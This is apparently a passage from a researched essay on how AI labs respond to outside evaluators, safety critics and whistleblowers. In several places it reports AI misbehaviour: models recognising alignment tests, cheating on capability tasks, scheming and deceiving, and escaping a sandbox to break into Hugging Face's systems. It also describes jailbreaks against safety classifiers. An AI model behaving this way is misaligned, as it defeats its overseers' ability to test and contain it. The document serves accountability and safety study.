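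Employers in Edelman's research had a similar advantage when judges accepted the employers' own grievance procedures as proof that they obeyed the law. The Californian fine is also small for the companies it covers, all of which have annual revenue above $500 million. A lab that expected to earn more than $1 million by releasing a model a day early could treat a single violation as a business expense, although few labs would want the publicity.

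The law has mostly preserved the parts of the frameworks that labs were already willing to keep: a published document, a stated method and a duty to report. Karnofsky has observed that legislators find it much easier to require something companies already do than something none of them does. By that reasoning, each lab that gave up its pause pledge made it harder to require a pause by law.

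## Whether labs act on what outside evaluators find

A threshold in a safety framework can stop a release only if testing shows that a model has crossed it. Labs do most of this testing themselves, on models they want to sell, so critics want outsiders to test the models too. These critics have asked for legal protection for people who test a model uninvited, access to more than a chat window, and testing before a model is finished. Labs have granted much of this to evaluators they chose, but much less to everyone else. It is harder to establish whether labs then fix what the evaluators find.

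### What the critics asked for

If the hiring assistant's auditor had never asked the lab for permission, sending the product thousands of invented CVs might have breached its terms of use, and the lab could have closed the auditor's account or threatened to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to do either to people who test models in good faith. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Several companies already made such promises to researchers who looked for security flaws in ordinary software, but these promises often did not clearly cover testing whether a model was biased or would help with a crime.

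A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a programme at each company to receive the reports, and a central body to pass them on to other companies. A trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others too, as Andy Zou's team had found.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes independent researchers from a lab's own staff and from contractors. Independent researchers are far more numerous, cover subjects the lab's staff may know little about, and can respond quickly to a new problem. The paper criticises policy debates for focusing on the tests that labs run or commission before release.

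Other critics wanted evaluators to have more access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors can't do a rigorous job with only black-box access, which lets them send requests to a model and read its replies. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a summary by one of the organisations that took part, recommends that auditors also look inside the model to understand why it behaves as it does. The paper also recommended giving auditors documents such as the lab's code, training data and internal test results.

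Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where the model could work out that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, which would have reassured anyone who saw only the answers. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning traces, which record its intermediate thinking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that 52% of the traces showed moderate or strong signs that the model had recognised a test of its alignment, against none in the comparison samples. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a real user, which is why Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need deeper access.

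The timing of tests matters too, because a lab's staff may use a model long before the public can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then, an earlier version might already have done damage inside the company. The extent of the damage depends partly on how the lab monitors the model and who responds to an alarm, which an evaluator can't learn by questioning the model.

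### Testing by invitation

Labs responded by bringing outsiders in through several routes. In 2023, OpenAI set up a red-teaming network of outside specialists it could call on to test its models. It also started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting conventional security flaws but not for finding ways to make the model misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid for some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Those schemes were mostly limited to vetted participants and a few dangers, such as biological weapons.

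Testing before release became more common too. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and METR and Apollo have tested many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI gave evaluators early versions as well as the ones it was considering for release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model, but they did their earlier work under confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish it.

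OpenAI says METR and Apollo have been able to read reasoning traces since GPT-5. This deeper access made some results more accurate. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. It first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but its staff then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours.

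All of this testing is still by invitation, and labs have been open about the limits they prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, wrote in 2025 that outside assessments could help confirm a lab's claims and supplement its expertise "where appropriate". METR's access to reasoning traces does little to help uninvited researchers, whom Longpre and colleagues most wanted to protect.

### What became of 1,120 findings

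The widest attempt to find out what labs do with outside evaluators' findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They gathered 1,120 distinct findings about leading models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning that a test had revealed something about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of labs' own frameworks.

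Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had defined beforehand. For each of these, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

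The 86% may include dangers that labs addressed, so it should not be read as the share they ignored. A company that repairs a safeguard may keep quiet to avoid helping the next attacker. It may also fix the fault in its next model as part of a general improvement, or fix it at once and credit nobody. Gamson called that last outcome pre-emption, and the study would count it as no response even though users got what the evaluator wanted. Findings from the summer of 2026 had also had only a few months to attract a response when the study came out.

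The count includes only published findings, so it may leave out flaws that an evaluator found before release under a confidentiality agreement and the lab fixed before anyone published. This could make labs look less responsive than they are. But a company can announce a specific fix that doesn't work, so the 25 findings with a documented response are not necessarily 25 solved problems.

Secrecy explains only part of the silence, though. A lab can acknowledge a report and say it has dealt with the problem without revealing how, much as software companies do when they publish a security update. Such a statement takes little effort to write, and without it, outsiders cannot tell a lab that quietly repaired its model from one that did nothing about the report. For most serious published findings, then, the public has no good way to check what the lab did. Casper has argued for years that labs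 should give auditors more access, which this result supports, but anyone who knows of a lab response that was missed can point to it.

### Industries in which companies have to answer

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that labs would respond more consistently if AI, like those industries, had formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Brundage and colleagues had already argued that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than other important industries.

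Inspectors in other industries can usually enter the sites they inspect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions nuclear power stations, banks, slaughterhouses and drug factories, and cites US laws that provide for on-site inspections. The response to an inspection matters as much as access. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but can't order anyone to follow them. When it sends one to the Department of Transportation, though, the department has to reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The board then publishes its opinion of the reply. An American AI lab that receives a worrying report from METR has no comparable duty to answer.

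*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a public body approve and supervise the organisations that assess AI systems. A company with an adverse finding would have to document how it responded and why, and send this to both the assessor and the supervising body. The assessor would then retest the system in the setting where people use it, and check that the repair had not broken something else. The supervising body would see the full report, including confidential parts, so the company could not hide a finding by calling it a trade secret.

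The retest is probably the most valuable part. After *Gender Shades*, IBM's own figure understated its remaining errors, and only a second test by the auditors revealed by how much. With the hiring assistant, the auditor would wait until the lab had announced its fix, then resubmit the matched CVs to the version that employers use.

Legislators have started to require outside evaluators and auditors, but they don't yet require anyone to check whether labs act on evaluators' findings. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories of the EU's code must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, and that SB 315 in Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. Such an audit could reveal that a lab had ignored its own framework, but it might not reveal that the lab had ignored an evaluator's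 findings unless the framework committed the lab to considering them.

### Fixes that followed outside tests

AI companies have announced some fixes prompted by outside evaluators. In September 2025 OpenAI described its work with two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with an attack on the model could have taken over the session and acted as the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute had sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led OpenAI to change its products or retrain its classifiers.

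Anthropic published a similar account that month. Both institutes had attacked the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons, including unreleased versions, and found several ways past them. Anthropic blocked particular tricks, but it had to redesign part of the system to counter one method of disguising requests. Anthropic had built the classifiers in response to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the outside testers improved a safeguard the company already needed.

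In the third case, Apollo, a private evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic reported the advice in the system card in May 2025 and said it had since largely corrected the problem. This is close to what the ControlAI adviser could not find, an outside evaluation that constrained a model before deployment. But Anthropic released the finished model, and readers must rely mainly on the company's own statement that further training worked.

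These cases had advantages that most published findings lack. The evaluators had early versions of the models or information about how the safeguards worked, and they reported to teams still working on those systems. They could demonstrate a particular fault, which engineers could then reproduce and repair. Customers also had an interest in the result, since few people would let an agent use their computer if a stranger could take it over. As far as the public accounts show, none of the fixes delayed a release. The pessimists predicted that labs would fix small faults, advertise the testing and release on schedule. That describes the ChatGPT Agent case fairly well, but it fits Anthropic's redesign less well because the redesign was more than a small repair.

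The evaluator's status may also help, since a lab has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with a government, but it does not guarantee a visible response. In 2026 the British institute's experts found a jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking material for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. That May, OpenAI described the attack as a lesson in how to design a strong test. It did not mention a repair, though it may well have made one.

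### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-2026, an accident showed how little these tests covered. OpenAI was testing models internally in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to restrict their internet access. The models got around the restrictions and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

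OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days in July and August. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure, and that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation was still a considerable change from testing a model through an interface, and few companies invite outsiders to examine an embarrassing accident within weeks of it happening.

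In September, the heads of two labs promised much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have continuing access to check whether it followed its stated safety practices. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft broadly supported the idea.

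OpenAI followed with four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists the company's safety cases among the areas. Assessors would check the evidence in these cases and whether staff had kept to the conditions. OpenAI also wanted them to attack its safeguards in realistic settings. The company would have time to fix a problem before the assessors published it, and could ask them to redact confidential information. The face-analysis vendors had similar time for repairs after *Gender Shades*, but such a delay also lets a lab prepare its reply before anyone else has read the criticism.

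### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. They would examine models during training, testing and use by OpenAI's staff, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour, including any that the company's own monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks reviewing some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings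 of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Altman's phrase did not specify what an evaluator would be allowed to do. Charnock and colleagues offer a reasonable standard, the same access that a lab gives its own senior alignment researchers or the employees who do similar risk assessments. The table compares their recommendations with the terms that became public in November.

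| | What Charnock and colleagues describe or recommend | OpenAI's November terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Talking to staff** | Interviews, meetings and demonstrations, as an employee would have | Apollo can talk to approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with others |
| **Internal messages** | Messaging channels are among the sources an evaluator could use | No access to OpenAI's internal Slack |
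| **Scope** | Monitoring, security controls and alignment throughout a model's life, with further access unless the lab gives a reason to refuse | Selected models, records and questions for each organisation, with OpenAI deciding on Transluce's requests for more |
| **Duration** | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| **Publication** | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Public reports after OpenAI has asked for redactions, and no Transluce results on models that only staff use |

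Some of the restrictions have sensible reasons. Someone who reads a lab's internal messages will come across trade secrets and private remarks that have nothing to do with safety. Charnock and colleagues accept this risk and suggest managing it with supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away, and waiting periods before they work for a competitor. They don't think it justifies keeping evaluators away from staff.

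Conversations with employees matter because an evaluator may not know what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to them. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Korbak, Wang and Balesni point out in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that an employee might also hesitate to speak frankly, since in October OpenAI fired the researcher who was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation.

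The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. The Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing, and it was the reason people wanted embedded evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will have access to at least one internal model but can publish results only about released ones. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press the company to act, which is a real safeguard, but the public won't know what it read. Transluce's published terms also don't require OpenAI to respond to the findings, so a flaw could end up on the Belfer Center's list even after an evaluator had been embedded at OpenAI for six weeks.

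The organisations did win the right to describe the limits on their work, which earlier evaluators often lacked. Transluce will list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its evidence, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Readers will therefore have a better chance of telling a clean result from an incomplete investigation.

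### A promise that critics could quote

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Evaluators can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

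Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but says they do not meet the commitment Altman made on 12 September. OpenAI says they fulfil what it promised under a White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

By early December the dispute had shifted to whether OpenAI was keeping even the November terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said the company had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Nightingale's researchers concluded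 in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test. Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

Outsiders can't settle who is right about the negotiations, and Apollo may yet get more. But the dispute suggests that the pledge has had some of the effect that defenders of slow binding would expect. Reporters and researchers immediately compared the agreements with Altman's words, and OpenAI had to defend the difference. If it had promised only a "pilot", the November terms would have looked generous. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. The details are not final, but outsiders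 at least have a date by which to judge whether the promise has become more binding.

Pessimists can point to the same programme. Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued against public-led oversight, saying that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate leading models and that outside organisations such as Apollo can help the industry keep itself safe. If legislators accept this, a narrow pilot could replace a legal right of inspection. The argument is much weaker if the evaluators say they can't see enough, so Apollo and Transluce's right to talk about their limits has some importance beyond their own reports.

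### Anthropic's record and the METR report

Anthropic had worked with an embedded evaluator before the incident. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. It was the first assessment of its kind at a leading lab, and the employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. One person could examine only a small part of a large company in three weeks, so the pilot is better evidence that the method works than that Anthropic is safe. Amodei later pledged an ongoing arrangement, which would be a much larger commitment than either the March pilot or OpenAI's six-week and four-month projects.

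METR's later work shows what outsiders can learn when they examine more than a finished model. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to measure how much automation speeds up the growth of a lab's AI capabilities. That depends on how the lab's researchers and agents work, so nobody can measure it by talking to a released chatbot. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of this kind for Anthropic. NPR reports that it described the company using AI to speed up model development significantly, and raised concerns about how close leading labs are to having AI build more powerful AI without human direction.

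Anthropic could fix a gap in its monitoring without giving up much, just as OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent in a day. But acting on the November report might mean slowing the research that keeps Anthropic ahead of its competitors. Some people alarmed by the report called for a law instead of waiting to see whether Anthropic would do that.

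## What happens to critics who work for the labs or depend on them

An outside evaluator such as Apollo can complain publicly when a lab narrows its access, and then test another lab's model. An employee who criticizes the lab risks losing a salary and shares, and has usually signed a confidentiality agreement.

People who worry about AI have good reasons to take these jobs anyway. If the lab with the hiring assistant employs its auditor, the auditor can examine the training data, hear about a launch months ahead and object while engineers can still change the model. In the government agency that Tilcsik studied, people hired to carry out a practice for show gradually turned it into a real one. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that Meta, Google and Twitter all hired idealistic people to build safeguards.

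But the job also gives the lab control over the auditor. A manager now chooses what the auditor works on, decides whether the auditor can publish a paper, and can fire the auditor. The lab can influence the auditor without making threats, because most people hesitate to embarrass their employer.

### What ethics staff managed to change

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics at technology companies. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk or more afraid to, so the interviews can't show how common any experience was, but they are better evidence of how the work gets done.

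Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics staff and said they would be happy to help. But the ethics staff could rarely order changes, so they had to persuade people. They did best when they found an ally in middle management, joined a project while it was still an idea, or offered automated tools that took engineers little time. One interviewee, whom the paper calls Kate, rarely mentioned fairness or ethics and instead offered to help product teams "make a better product".

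Ethics staff did worst when their advice threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their companies judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users. An intern called James had to look for proof that limiting harmful activity on a platform would save more money than it cost, and never saw any. He also had three bosses in a three-month internship because the company kept reorganising its teams. Each reorganisation could cut ethics staff off from colleagues they had spent months winning over.

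Like the "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, Kate could more easily argue for correcting a model than for not building it, though several interviewees mentioned cases where the right answer was not to use AI at all. Still, Ali and colleagues think the charge of ethics washing is too simple, because some products did change. Whether a product changed depended a lot on who happened to be on the team.

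This arrangement is hard on the people involved. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to be the one who had to tell a team to cancel a launch, with no protection afterwards.

### Whether anyone would miss the ethics office

These employees lacked power as strategic contingency theory defines it. Under the theory, which Hickson, Hinings and colleagues set out in 1971, a unit has power if it copes with an uncertainty that matters to the organisation, is hard to replace, and does work that other units depend on. An ethics office's power therefore depends on whether it can refuse to approve a product, whether it has ever done so, whether product teams obey it, and what would go wrong if the company closed it. If nothing would go wrong, the office is symbolic, even if its staff are sincere.

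An office with real power can still disappoint if it is too small for the company or enforces its rules only when no deadline is near. The definition may also be too strict, since a researcher with no authority can sometimes change an engineer's mind. But the definition relies on facts that an auditor or a journalist could check, while sincerity is very hard to check.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on problems such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year, and Google could ignore their recommendations. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council after nine days, saying the council could not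 work as intended in the current environment.

The employees had no seat on the council but got it cancelled within days, before its members had advised Google on anything. Selznick had seen a similar pattern in the Tennessee Valley, where groups that could cause trouble had more influence than people with official positions. But Google could give up a committee much more easily than a product.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

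Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had helped invent model cards, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and other researchers wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from internet text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru set conditions, including that Google explain who had objected and why, and offered to agree a leaving date if it would not meet them. She also criticised Google's treatment of women and minority staff in an email to a group of colleagues. In early December Google cut off her access to its systems.

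Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had accepted her resignation at once because her email to colleagues was not what it expected from a manager. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline, though they needed two weeks. Gebru said that Google had fired her for objecting to censorship and for speaking up about discrimination. "Fired" seems the more accurate word, because both sides agree that she had offered to discuss a date for leaving, which means she had not chosen to leave that day. The paper passed academic peer review and appeared in March 2021.

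Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been raising concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts could be true, because an employee who wants to prove mistreatment needs documents that usually belong to the employer.

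Google later changed its procedures for reviewing research and handling the departure of senior staff, and its chief executive apologised for the distrust the affair had caused. But Google announced the new procedures on the day it dismissed Mitchell. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed more than a year later still mentioned Gebru as an example of the risk that ethics staff from marginalised backgrounds take.

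### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Two of its leading researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, ran the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was an unusually concrete commitment of something expensive that every team at a lab wants more of.

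OpenAI's promise to give the team a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023 was still open to dispute. Its supply was growing quickly, so that fifth would soon be a much smaller share of the total. The promise also set no yearly amount, and nobody outside the company could check what the team received.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman accepted that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research groups. That might have been a sensible way to organise it, but it also left nobody who could cite a budget and ask for the rest of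 it.

The team did publish research, including experiments on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, so the promise was not entirely empty. But OpenAI announced a new flagship model, GPT-4o, the week Sutskever and Leike resigned, and the team's end did not visibly delay any product. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work and left for Anthropic that August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by then.

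### From an exit contract to a law

Some of the people who left were not free to say why. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who did not sign within sixty days could lose the equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

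Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision allowing it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban also bound the company. Few criticisms of a lab have produced such a quick and definite result. The change cost OpenAI little money and let former employees speak without risking most of what they owned.

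In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They wrote that without effective government oversight of AI companies, staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (quoted in South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles.

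| What the letter asked for | What staff have now |
|---|---|
| No contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of equity for it | OpenAI's releases from 2024, and a similar promise from Anthropic |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation | California requires an anonymous internal channel at large developers, but it need not reach an independent organisation |
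| Freedom to raise concerns in public while protecting trade secrets | Mostly up to each company |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other routes have failed | No general protection in the United States, and a limited one in the EU |

Whistleblower Network News reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employee agreements, and that five senators had asked Altman about the agreements. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also wrote to Altman, citing a test of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing in India that had gone ahead without the approval of OpenAI's safety board. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee's disclosure forced it to retract the denial, so outsiders would probably never have learned of the test without a whistleblower.

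OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024, and in mid-2025 it was still the only leading lab to have published one in full. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. New employees should read their own contracts before relying on these employers' promises.

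California's SB 53 gives firmer protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

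California's SB 53 protects a safety researcher who warns the attorney general that a model might help someone build a weapon. It does not protect an employee who takes the same warning to a journalist or an outside evaluator. An engineer on a product team must rely on older, more general laws, which mainly cover reports of illegal conduct. Federal rules also forbid companies to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

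### The dismissals of October 2026

That gap became important when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. It reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires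 Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs. OpenAI had reason to be nervous about security, since one of its engineers had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was told orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. OpenAI told Wang that she had opened an executive's email. Wang said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of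 its short-term interests.

On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In it they denied being behind a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would be harder to monitor. They said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see.

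Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Disappearing messages keep an employer from checking what someone sent, but they don't show that the person sent a secret. A company also has to be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, including safety staff. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treats other employees who break the same rules. Three dismissals from the safety staff would look like retaliation if engineers who discuss their work on Signal usually get a warning, but OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if those engineers usually lose their jobs.

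OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking, as The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. Safety staff need to consult outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more chances to break a confidentiality rule, and a company that wants to dismiss them can more easily find a breach.

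SB 53 might not help Korbak even if his whole account is true, because METR is not on the law's list of people staff can report to. His claim would be stronger if he had also warned a manager about a catastrophic danger and could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether it would promise not to fire whistleblowers. They wanted answers by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that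 the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

On the day of the House letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. If so, the two employees had been right about something important, and OpenAI adopted better monitoring only after an accident that the monitoring might have prevented.

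The fear about METR came only partly true. OpenAI had not ended the relationship by November, when it included METR in its agreements on embedded evaluation. But even if the dismissals were fair, staff may be more guarded with evaluators, as the three have since warned.

### Money, jobs and access outside the labs

Critics who leave a lab often join another. Leike, like Schulman, went to Anthropic. Others set up on their own or join research groups. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, wanting more freedom to publish, and was later lead author of the auditing plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside organisations gain people who know how labs work, but their evaluators may be investigating former colleagues or possible future employers.

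Critics' ties to the labs became a political problem in September 2026, when the leaders of several labs had just endorsed outside checks and a possible slowdown, and someone had to decide who would do the checking. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes safety organisations that employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the labs' models for free in their research, and take money from funders concerned with existential risk. Anthropic had suggested METR as a possible evaluator, but sceptics in the industry said competitors would not accept METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

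*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports more of these ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Some critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on AI risk.

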